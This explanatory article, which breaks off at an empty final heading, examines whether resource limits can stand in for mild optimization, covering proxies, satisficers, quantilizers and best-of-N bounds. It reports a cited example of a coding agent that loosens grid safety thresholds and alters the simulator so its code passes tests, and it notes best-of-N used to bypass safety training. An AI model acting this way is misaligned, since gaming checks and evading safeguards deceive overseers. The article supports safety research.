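# Limits on compute, search and planning horizon as substitutes for mild optimization

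## Mild optimization and the appeal of resource limits

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal only until the result is good enough, rather than continuing toward extreme solutions. Researchers in AI safety took up the idea because a system that searches for the highest score can find results its designers never intended, and these can get worse as the search improves. One appealing way to make a system optimize mildly is to limit how many options it compares, how much computation it uses, or how far ahead it plans. These limits make the system weaker, but whether they also make its results mild depends on what goes wrong when a system optimizes hard.

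### Proxies

The usual example comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The operators of a very capable machine ask it to paint one car pink. They also want it to leave the neighbors' cars alone and use no more paint than the job needs, but they cannot write down everything they want. They can write down a score that is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This score is a proxy, a quantity that the system optimizes but that only approximates what its designers want.

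For a machine of modest ability the proxy works well, since nearly every ordinary way to score 1 involves painting a car. But the machine's estimate of the probability that a car is pink never quite reaches 1, and some further measure (a second coat, a second car, a guard on the garage) can always raise it. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected score.

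Designers use proxies because they often cannot measure the outcome they care about, and they tend to trust a proxy that correlates with that outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this correlation describes the outcomes people have seen so far and does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy score is the best one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a text generator has three possible outputs and its proxy mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that the third output has in abundance.

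| Output | How often the generator produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Anyone who sampled from this generator would conclude that the proxy was sound, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third rarely appears. But a system that maximizes the proxy always picks the third output.

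That third output is a small-scale example of an extreme outcome, a result far outside what ordinary attempts at the task would produce, where the proxy is least trustworthy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as one form of Goodhart's law. The law is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Strong optimization moves the system out of the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. While optimization is weak, there may be no sign that the proxy will fail.

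Optimizing a proxy often raises true reward at first and then lowers it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a toy problem with five outputs in which true reward starts at 0.31, climbs to about 0.67 as optimization pressure on the proxy increases, and then falls to 0.40. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stretch in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. A curve of this shape is the main reason for hoping that a moderate amount of optimization is safe, but the shape depends on where the proxy's errors lie. When the largest error in the same toy problem is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start, so there is no safe early stretch in which to stop.

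In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) use a railway junction to illustrate how much harm a small error in a proxy can do. Two trains approach the junction, where a machine controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. The machine's proxy assigns the same values to the first three but 1.0 to the collision. Maximizing this proxy causes a crash every time, whereas setting the switches at random would cause one a quarter of the time. The paper's general theorem is that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single outcome can be enough for catastrophe in the limit of strong optimization. The theorem shows that such proxies exist but not how likely training is to produce one, and Cross and colleagues expect that the most natural proxies meeting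 a strict test would be well behaved.

### What mildness asks for

The fullest early statement of the problem is in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. The problem is how to build systems that optimize no more than they have to. Such a system would put in enough effort to be fairly sure of a fairly good result, and its plans would be clever but not the cleverest it could find.

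Giving a system a smaller goal does not make it optimize mildly. A system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips may still use every resource it can reach to make sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors have not miscounted. A penalty for side effects does not ensure mildness either, because the penalty is another proxy. A system that drives measured side effects toward zero might work hard to keep bystanders from noticing what it does. Arbital therefore treats mildness and low impact as complements, since a mild optimizer is less likely to exploit a subtle flaw in an impact measure.

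### Satisficers

The obvious fix is to replace "as high as possible" with "high enough". A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected score exceeds a fixed threshold. Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people decide, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later suggested satisficing as a design for AI.

Capping the score does not prevent extreme plans. The pink-car score is already capped at 1, and the machine still goes to extremes to make reaching the cap more certain. A satisficer in the proper sense instead sets a threshold on the expected score, so it accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. Painting one car and stopping qualifies, but so does consuming the galaxy for a 0.99999999 chance. The agent carries out whichever qualifying plan its search finds first.

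A system searching for plans may not find the easy ones first. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a clever system asked to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, because that plan is simple to state and meets the threshold.

Satisficing has a further problem if the agent can rewrite itself or build other agents. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out that a world containing an agent that maximizes some score has at least as high an expected score as a world containing one that satisfices it, so becoming a maximizer is an easy way to meet the threshold. A commenter on the post described a case in which it is the only way. A game-show contestant needs an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 or goes on to a round that offers her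 9 and then, if she declines, 10. As a satisficer she would have to accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, below her threshold. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

Armstrong's title, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", slightly overstates the case, since a satisficer that already meets its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. But the threshold gives it no reason not to become one, or not to build a maximizer and leave the work to it.

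### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer that does disfavor strange plans. It starts from a base distribution over actions or outputs, which designers assume to be acceptably safe and use as the reference for measuring how far a system deviates. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests basing this distribution on human behavior, so that the actions people would probably take get the most weight. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

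The fraction q sets how hard the system optimizes. When q is 1, the system simply imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward 0, it comes to take the highest-scoring action that distribution contains (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

Sampling from the generator with three outputs without any selection gives an average true quality of 0.74, and maximizing the proxy gives 0.4. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples from the top half of the distribution by proxy score. The bad third output makes up 2 of those 50 percentage points and the good first output makes up the other 48, so the quantilizer picks the bad output 4% of the time. Its average quality is 0.88, higher than under either alternative, and no one has to identify the bad output in advance. Taylor proved a bound on how much more harm a quantilizer can do than its base distribution.

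This depends on the bad output being rare to begin with. If the generator had produced it 30% of the time, the same quantilizer would pick it 60% of the time. Someone has to supply a base distribution that is safe and useful enough that a random choice from its top fraction will probably accomplish the task. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem with quantilizers, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such trusted distributions would come from.

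The standard way to get a base distribution is to learn it from people, for instance by training a model on human behavior and using it to predict what a good person would do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* finds a tradeoff between safety and usefulness in this approach. A single draw from such a model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare in what people do. Selecting harder from the model makes solving quantum chemistry more feasible, but it also makes a takeover more likely. Carey's guarantees also hold only if the human demonstrations adequately convey whatever the written score leaves out. That is easy to arrange for painting a car, but it is unclear what the demonstrations would be for work that no human has ever done.

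### Why limit resources instead

A resource limit looks simpler to specify than a satisficer or a quantilizer. A satisficer needs a further rule to exclude the extreme plans that clear its threshold, and a quantilizer needs a trustworthy model of ordinary behavior as its base distribution. A resource limit seems to need only a number. Software can stop after comparing a hundred options, or a timer can end a computation, and an inspector can confirm that either limit was in force without understanding the goal.

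Designers can limit a system's search, its run-time computation or its planning depth. A search budget limits how many candidates, positions or attempts the system may examine before it acts. Run-time computation is the computation the system uses while answering or acting, as opposed to what its developers used to train it. In a system that plans by simulating the future, planning depth is the number of steps ahead that it explicitly simulates.

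Theory gives some support to the idea of limiting an agent's capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a fixed proxy brings about catastrophe, while simple or random behavior remains safe. In their example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and is scored on reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a highly capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a change accepted. At some level of capability between the two, the outcome is better than with no agent, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' Law.

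The law supports resource limits less than it seems to. It establishes that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of pressure exist, but it gives no method for finding them. Its formal limit is also on distance from a base distribution, not on resources. The agent maximizes its expected proxy reward, multiplied by a number that represents optimization pressure, minus a penalty for departing from a baseline set of policies. Resource limits had seemed to make such a baseline unnecessary.

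People were limiting resources long before anyone proved such theorems. Taylor and colleagues observed in 2016 that game designers often restrict how deeply a computer opponent may search, especially in chess, where an unrestricted program is vastly stronger than any human. The designers want to challenge the player but not too much, which is hard to specify, and a shallow search is a workable substitute. The precedent is encouraging but unusual, because a beatable opponent is supposed to be weak, whereas a system that paints a car is supposed to do it well.

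Taylor and colleagues added that many AI systems of the time were mild optimizers only because they lacked resources and capabilities, and that this would become harder to rely on as AI improved. They thought designers might be able to tune a system's capabilities so that it could achieve only good-enough results, provided it would not acquire more resources. But they said a lasting solution should not depend on the system's inability to come up with a particular strategy. A limit that works only by preventing the system from finding a plan to consume the galaxy would not meet that standard.

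## Limited effort and ordinary outcomes are different properties

The case for using a resource limit as a substitute for mild optimization is that extreme plans are hard to find, so a system that cannot search for long will not find them. This argument has four premises:

1. More extreme outcomes take more search to find.
2. The limit bounds how much the system searches.
3. No search happens outside what the limit counts.
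4. Some setting of the limit leaves the system able to do its task but unable to reach the extremes.

If all four premises hold, a designer who finds the right setting gets mild results without having to define mildness. But each premise can fail independently, and some kinds of limit are more prone to a given failure than others.

### What the premises need

Extreme plans take more search to find only if the system generates ordinary plans earlier, which depends on how it generates plans. This matters especially for a search budget, which limits the number of plans considered regardless of their order.

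A limit bounds the search only if the quantity it restricts rises and falls with the amount of searching. Planning depth is a poor measure of search because a planner that looks only three steps ahead, with 100 options at each step, can still compare a million sequences of actions. Time is also a poor measure, since a faster chip can do more search in the same second.

The premise that no search happens elsewhere is hardest to defend for limits on run-time computation. Training may already have done the search and stored the results (amortized search), or the system may have another program do the search. Even for a simple machine, the amount of search depends on whether the work of building it is included. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers optimized once, when they built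 it, but the machine has to optimize afresh in every game. A limit on its computation per game excludes all of the programmers' work.

The last premise requires a gap between two thresholds. Let T be the smallest budget at which the system finds an acceptable plan, and E the smallest at which it finds an extreme plan that it would choose instead. A safe budget B has to satisfy T ≤ B < E. T is higher when the task is hard, and E is lower when an exploit is easy to find, so a hard task with an easy exploit may have no safe budget, whatever kind of limit the designer uses.

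Vansh Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a small case in which even limited changes to a system's behavior do harm. The case uses the version of the five-output problem where the proxy most overrates a common output, and the system can change its behavior only along one dimension and by a limited amount. The largest change allowed lowers true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. Smaller changes lower it less, but none raises it.

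### Which plans come first

Taylor and colleagues' paper-clip satisficer is a counterexample to the first premise. The first plan it considers is to make as many clips as is physically possible. It finds that this plan qualifies and stops searching. No limit on search could have prevented this, because the system examined only one plan, the fewest it can examine and still act.

A search can reach a drastic plan first because the plan is simple. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats a problem as difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, regardless of how much of the world that solution uses up. A considerate plan needs a stopping rule and a list of things to leave alone, while "make as many as possible" needs neither, so a system that tries short plans before long ones will reach the considerate plan later.

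In this case a larger budget could produce a milder result. A system that examined a hundred qualifying plans and chose the one that used the least steel would probably do less damage than one that took the first qualifying plan it found.

Limiting a program's effort does not make it more likely to choose a mild plan from those it finds. Arbital points out that once a program has ranked its plans, taking the top one is as easy as picking at random from the good ones. A system also doesn't have to be powerful to find an exploit. As a simple example, Taylor and colleagues cite Tom Murphy's 2013 program for playing Super Mario Bros., a fairly weak learner that exploited glitches in the game.

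The order in which a system tries plans can greatly affect how much search it needs. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a system that has to output 10 million bits with no two neighboring bits the same. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 qualify, one starting with 0 and the other with 1. A system that tried strings at random would never find either. A system that tried short computer programs would find one almost at once, because a few lines of code can alternate 0 and 1. Yudkowsky replied that the problem looks trivial to people because the program that solves it comes very early in the ordering of possible programs.

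Designers can try to make ordinary plans come first, for instance by having the system draw plans from a model of what people usually do. This makes the first premise much more plausible. But that model is a base distribution, which a resource limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Measuring how hard a system optimizes

In the premises, "search" refers to effort and "extreme" describes results. The two are easy to confuse because people use "optimizing hard" for both. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization, and therefore how to penalize a system for doing too much of it.

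Yudkowsky's measure, which he set out in *Optimization* (2008) and refined in *Measuring Optimization Power*, looks only at results. It takes all the possible outcomes, counts those that the system would rank at least as high as the one it achieved, and expresses the rarity of that group in bits:

bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

A system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8 ÷ 2), or 2 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. If the outcomes aren't equally likely, the calculation uses their default probabilities instead of counts.

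Suppose a system has to hit a single target among 2^20 (1,048,576) outcomes, all equally likely by default. Success counts as 20 bits of optimization, whatever method the system uses. If the system draws outcomes blindly and learns only whether each one is the target, it will need about a million draws on average. If it can ask which half of the remaining outcomes contains the target, it will need 20 questions, because each answer halves the possibilities. The blind method therefore takes about 50,000 times as many steps to achieve the same 20 bits.

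| Budget | Chance of success with blind draws | Chance of success with halving questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in 52,000 | Certain |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,049 | Certain |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | Certain |

With 10 questions, the system narrows the outcomes to 1,024 and guesses among them. A budget of 1,000 steps almost guarantees that the blind system fails but does not constrain the other system.

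Yudkowsky kept effort separate from this measure. A commenter objected that climbing a single hill seems to take less power than finding the highest peak in a mountain range, even if both end points are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that the difference was one of effort. A search that succeeds immediately for one kind of mind might stall for another.

To account for effort, *Optimization* suggests measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. One commenter noted that without such a correction, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. By this definition, the optimization a system achieves equals its efficiency multiplied by its resources, so a resource limit caps optimization only while efficiency stays the same. Legg and Hutter describe getting the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI research. If that research succeeds,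 the same resource limit will allow more optimization in the next generation of systems.

A summary of Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), gives another possible divisor: the optimization that went into the system beforehand. Systems can rank very differently under the two divisors. A trained model that answers immediately looks efficient if the divisor is run-time computation, but much less efficient if the divisor includes training.

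Legg and Hutter's own measure leaves resources out. It scores an agent by its expected reward across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward there, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". A smaller brain would not make a rat more intelligent than a person if the two could learn and solve problems equally well. They accept that a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would score highly if it worked across enough environments, although it would do almost no searching when it answered.

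Their measure is also a poor guide to how strong a system is at one thing. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. Even if someone could compute universal intelligence, a cap on it would allow a system with superhuman skill in a single dangerous field. Taylor and colleagues suggested looking for a way to penalize displays of high intelligence, but they wanted the penalty to make a system reach its goal quickly and with little waste, not just to make it behave less intelligently.

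### Rare successes and drastic side effects

Bits of optimization measure a system's results, but only by how rare its success is under its own ranking of outcomes. A system limited to a few bits could therefore still take extreme actions. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose sole goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. About half of the possible outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit. It would still score about 1 bit if it vaporized the coin and then built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power an endless search for evidence that something had tricked it.

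The score leaves out nearly everything people would object to in this story. The same is true of the car painter's proxy, which gives a galaxy of pink cars the same value as a single one. To count the galaxy as extreme, a measure has to compare the whole outcome, including everything the proxy ignores, with what ordinary attempts produce.

This means someone has to specify what is ordinary, which is difficult. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which is what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. A commenter on the review argued that finding this distribution is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco represents very different amounts of optimization in the two places. The commenter also imagined two buttons, one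 that delivers a taco and one that delivers the best possible world. Pressing either takes the same effort, but their scores in bits differ vastly.

The review also looked for a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but found no satisfactory one. Utilities, the numbers that represent an agent's preferences, have no natural zero or unit, so a good measure should give the same answer whichever scale someone uses. One candidate met this requirement by measuring every outcome relative to the worst one, but adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible and has no chance of happening could make the measured optimization as small as one liked. Another candidate equated extra bits with extra units of utility, so doubling the scale doubled the measured optimization.

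A lot of effort can also produce an ordinary outcome. By 2008 programmers had built a program that did nothing but play checkers, and its moves from the standard starting position were provably correct. One comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* called it the most powerful optimizer possible for that game.

*Domain-limited optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, builds a safety proposal on this kind of case. Dovetail hypothesizes that very powerful optimizers could be safe if they acted on only a restricted part of the world's state, much as electricity carries huge amounts of energy but stays in the wires. Dovetail presents the idea as speculative, and no one has shown how to confine a general-purpose AI system this way. If it worked, though, the system's effort would not need a limit.

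A separate weakness of limits on speed is that they do not cap the total amount of optimization. Dovetail uses "optimization power" for the rate, meaning the amount of optimization per unit of time. A system that gains one bit per second hits a one-in-a-million target in 20 seconds, and one that gains one bit per day hits it in 20 days.

### A budget guarantees only what it controls

Developers of language models already use several kinds of budget to restrain optimization, and Wahi compares what they guarantee. A developer who is improving a model against a proxy can penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from a reference distribution. A developer who is revising the model's written instructions rather than the model itself can set an edit budget, which caps how much of the text can change at each step.

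The KL penalty acts on behavior, and this makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Suppose that both the proxy and the true reward run from 0 to 1, and that each unit of divergence costs 50 points. A system that maximizes the proxy minus this penalty will never accept a divergence above 0.02, because it can gain at most 1 point by moving. Wahi gives a bound on how much the proxy's average error can then change:

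change in average error ≤ M × √(divergence ÷ 2)

M is the width of the range of the proxy's possible errors. In this example the error runs from −1 to 1, so M is 2 and the change can be at most 0.2. The guarantee limits how much more misleading the proxy can become than it was at the starting point, but does not ensure that the task will go better.

An edit budget gives no such bound, because the length of an edit doesn't determine how much it changes a model's behavior. Even a one-line instruction can change it a great deal. A single edit can also replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a large one. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt that had the model use an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model became no more precise at identifying defects.

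Like the edit budget, limits on search, computation and planning depth control quantities that are easy to count and have some influence on behavior, but they don't control behavior directly. A cap of 1,000 candidates guarantees only that the system compares no more than 1,000 candidates. Any further guarantee requires knowing where the candidates come from and how the system chooses among them.

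Even when the limit is on behavior, a more tightly limited system may exploit a proxy more than a less limited one. Wahi constructs an example with three outputs, all equally likely at the start and all worthless, where the proxy wrongly gives full marks to the second. One system can move to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.28 from the starting distribution. Another can move only to about 0.33, 0.4 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013. The second system moves less, but its proxy score rises from 0.33 to 0.4 because it moves toward the output the proxy overrates, while the first system's score falls to 0.15. The KL bound holds for both systems, but it only limits how much the error can change and does not predict how close a system will come to that limit.

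### Calibrating a known method

A designer can still use an effort limit to control how extreme outcomes are when the search method is fixed and well understood. Suppose the designer with 2^20 outcomes wants to keep the chance of hitting the target to about one in a thousand. The right budget is 1,000 blind draws or 10 halving questions. Swapping the two numbers would make the blind search almost useless and leave the halving search unrestricted.

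Some practical methods are nearly this transparent. In best-of-N, a system draws N candidates from a model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Wahi computes the exact chance of each output in the five-output problem from N and the model's original probabilities. A game designer can have people play a chess program at several search depths and keep the depth the players enjoy. Taylor and colleagues give early stopping as another example of improvised mild optimization. Developers end a training run before the model fits its training data as closely as it can, because a model that fits too closely does worse on new data.

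Calibration needs evidence of real success that is independent of the proxy. The game designer can watch people play, and developers can test a model on data kept out of training. Wahi warns against using the proxy to decide when to stop, since true performance may start to fall while the proxy is still rising. Taylor and colleagues proposed building versions of Atari-style games with deliberate glitches that only a particularly clever sequence of actions could exploit. Researchers could then check which designs score well without using the glitches. Such a test could show how much search it takes to find each known glitch, but not how much it takes to find glitches that nobody had planted or noticed.

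The harder condition to meet is that the method stays fixed. According to Arbital, a satisficer might stay mild if all its thinking ran locally on fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and if it built nothing in its surroundings more complicated than a pocket calculator. A chess program comes close to this, but a general-purpose system that can learn better ways to search, or write a program to search for it, does not. Suppose a designer calibrates a budget of 1,000 steps for a system that draws blindly, and the system then discovers that it can check which half of the remaining options contains the target. It will now hit the target every time in 20 steps, and an inspector will see that it used only 2% of its budget.

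## Limits on the number of candidates

A cap on the number of candidates is the easiest resource limit to analyze, because best-of-N is a fixed and simple search method. It draws N outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest score. The draws are random and independent, so a small sample is unlikely to include an output that the model rarely produces. Researchers have worked out much of the method's mathematics, and developers use it to improve a model's answers and to select examples for further training.

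### The N-fold ceiling

Suppose the model produces a certain output with probability p on each draw. Best-of-N can return that output only if it appears among the N candidates. This happens with probability at most N × p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Best-of-N therefore cannot make any output more than N times as likely as under the model alone, no matter how wrong the proxy's score is.

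Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for a proxy that never produces ties:

chance of returning an output = F^N − G^N

F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than this output, and G is the chance that it scores lower. For the output with the top score, F is 1 and G is 1 − p, so the system returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the output is rare, this is close to N × p, so the highest-scoring outputs come close to the ceiling. Low-scoring outputs become less likely as N grows.

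The same limit applies to expected harm, which is the sum of each output's harm multiplied by its probability. If no output does negative harm, each term can grow at most N-fold, and so can the total. For example, if a model's draws do $1 of damage on average, best-of-50 will do at most $50 on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful or where the proxy is wrong.

The guarantee limits expected damage to N times the average damage per draw, so it is weak when that average is high. If one draw in a million does $1 billion of damage, that alone adds $1,000 to the average, which best-of-50 could raise to $50,000. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* pointed out that a quantilizer's guarantee disappears if there is no upper bound on how far an action's proxy score can exceed its real value. Best-of-N's guarantee fails under the same condition.

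### Best-of-N compared with a quantilizer

A quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of its base distribution and discards the rest, so each remaining output becomes 1/q times as likely. If q is 1/N, this factor is N, which is also the most that best-of-N can multiply any output's probability. Beirami and colleagues analyze a method called rewind-and-repeat, which draws from a model until a candidate's score reaches a threshold. If a fraction q of draws reach it, this method produces the same distribution as a quantilizer and needs 1/q draws on average. When q is 1/N, that average is N draws, the same number that best-of-N uses.

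The two methods treat outputs below the very top differently. The table shows how much each method changes an output's probability when N is 10 and q is 0.1, for a model whose individual outputs are all rare.

| Output's position in the model's ranking by proxy | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 9.1 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
| 95th percentile | 6.3 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
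| 85th percentile | 2.3 times as likely | Never returned |
| 50th percentile | 0.02 times as likely | Never returned |

About 65% of best-of-10's outputs come from the top tenth. Its output outscores a fresh draw from the model 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the quantilizer. Best-of-10 therefore optimizes slightly less strongly overall, but its worst case is the same.

The case for counting a cap on candidates as mild optimization is therefore much stronger than for most resource limits, because the cap controls how far behavior can move from a reference, as a quantilizer's q does. Sampling more candidates is also an inefficient way to improve results, since each doubling of N adds only about one bit of optimization. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that selecting from a model this way probably cannot compete with training a larger model for longer.

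### Average divergence and worst-case ratios

Researchers usually report how far best-of-N moves a model as a KL divergence rather than as a ceiling. To compute it, take each output's new probability divided by its old one, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the outputs that the system now returns. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, best-of-N satisfies

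KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

An output a fraction u of the way up the ranking becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the returned outputs gives the formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. The bound is 0.64 at N = 4, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the proxy prefers 1. As N grows, the system comes to output 1 almost every time, and the true divergence levels off at log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that N draws rarely include the same one twice. It can be far too high when the model gives nearly the same answer every time, as it does when asked for the capital of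 France.

Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while a rare output becomes far more common. Raising one output's probability from one in a million to 1%, and scaling all the others down to make room, produces a divergence of only 0.08. Best-of-2 has a larger bound on its divergence, 0.19, but it can at most double any output's probability. A cap of two candidates therefore gives a much stronger guarantee against rare disasters than a KL penalty that allows the same divergence.

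*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) connects the two kinds of guarantee. It bounds the Rényi divergences for best-of-N. This family of measures includes KL divergence and has a parameter that, as it increases, gives more weight to the largest ratios. As the parameter goes to infinity, the bound approaches log N, the logarithm of the N-fold ceiling.

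KL divergence can also fail to capture obvious changes in a model's behavior. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that models at the same KL divergence can behave in radically different ways, and reports large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

### A ceiling relative to the sampler

Suppose a model produces a disastrous output once in a million draws. With N = 100, the system returns it at most once in 10,000 uses. If further training raises the output's probability to 1%, it will appear among the 100 candidates 63% of the time, and if the proxy ranks it first, the system will return it every time it appears. The risk rises even though the cap and the proxy stay the same, because training changes how likely the model is to produce the output on each draw.

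The cap on candidates controls how mild the optimization is, but only relative to the model that supplies them. The cap therefore still needs a trustworthy base distribution, and checking that the model is safe enough can take far more draws than the system will make in one use. To be 95% confident that an output has a probability below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million draws without seeing it, and would have to be able to recognize it.

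A model's rare outputs can be harmful as well as unusually good. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a model trained to imitate people and asked to write as a good and capable biologist. Drawing many samples might yield that biologist on the best day of their career, but it might also yield a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. People can also use this method to seek harmful outputs deliberately. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-N with an adversarial score is an effective way to bypass a model's safety training.

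The ceiling also multiplies when a system selects repeatedly. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and at each one it draws 4 candidate actions and carries out the best. A particular sequence of actions can then become up to 4^50 (about 10^30) times as likely as it would be without selection. If the agent instead drew 4 complete sequences and chose among them at the end, it would still draw 200 actions, but the ceiling would be 4.

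The difference matters even when no single action looks unusual. Suppose each of 50 steps offers a careful action and a careless one, and the model is equally likely to propose either. On its own, the model acts carelessly at all 50 steps about once in 10^15 runs. If the proxy scores the careless action slightly higher, an agent that draws 4 candidates at each step takes the careless action unless all 4 are careful, which happens 1 time in 16. The agent therefore acts carelessly at all 50 steps in about 4% of runs.

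Beirami and colleagues prove that when a language model selects text one block at a time, the KL bound for the whole text is the sum of the bounds for each selection. Fifty selections among 4 candidates each therefore have a combined bound of about 32, while a single selection among complete texts would need more than 10^14 candidates to reach that bound. This accumulation also makes selecting in blocks attractive, because it generally gets similar results with about a tenth as many candidates per selection.

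The ceiling also depends on every candidate coming from the same distribution. A system that uses the scores of its earlier attempts to revise the next one, as coding agents do after a failed test, draws from a new distribution each time. Its later attempts may be far more likely than its first to contain an exploit, and then the number of attempts no longer bounds the increase in the chance of an exploit.

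### When more candidates make the result worse

The ceiling limits how bad things can get, but a designer cannot use it to determine whether 100 candidates will give a better result than 10. In practice the proxy is often a reward model, a model trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied optimization against reward models in 2022, when the main task was to establish that true reward rises and then falls. Later work has tried to predict when it will start to fall.

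*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the fall to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring candidate tends to be one that the proxy overrated, just as the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to result from a large error.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a calculation. Rank all of a model's possible outputs by proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the outputs a fraction u of the way up. The expected true quality of the winner is

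V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Best-of-N gives each position u in the ranking a weight of N × u^(N−1). At N = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1%. The weights depend only on the order of the scores, so rescaling the proxy doesn't change them. A proxy's average accuracy can mislead because most of the average comes from outputs that best-of-N almost never returns.

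True quality can fall as N grows only if Q turns downward somewhere, meaning that past some point in the ranking, higher-scoring outputs are worse. An extra candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the change is the difference in quality between their two positions. After N candidates, the effect of drawing another depends mainly on the slope of Q near N/(N + 1), so the effect of the 100th depends mostly on how quality changes within the top 1%.

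Khalaf and colleagues state that as N grows, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or turns exactly once. They claim this for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Gui and colleagues prove that V can have as many turns as Q has, but no more. Suppose an output is correct only if it scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th. The system is then right 41% of the time with one candidate, 63% with 3, 29% with 25, and 95% with 300. A designer who stopped at the first peak would miss the better result at 300, and one who tested only 3 and 300 candidates would miss the dip between them.

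### How the proxy's largest errors behave

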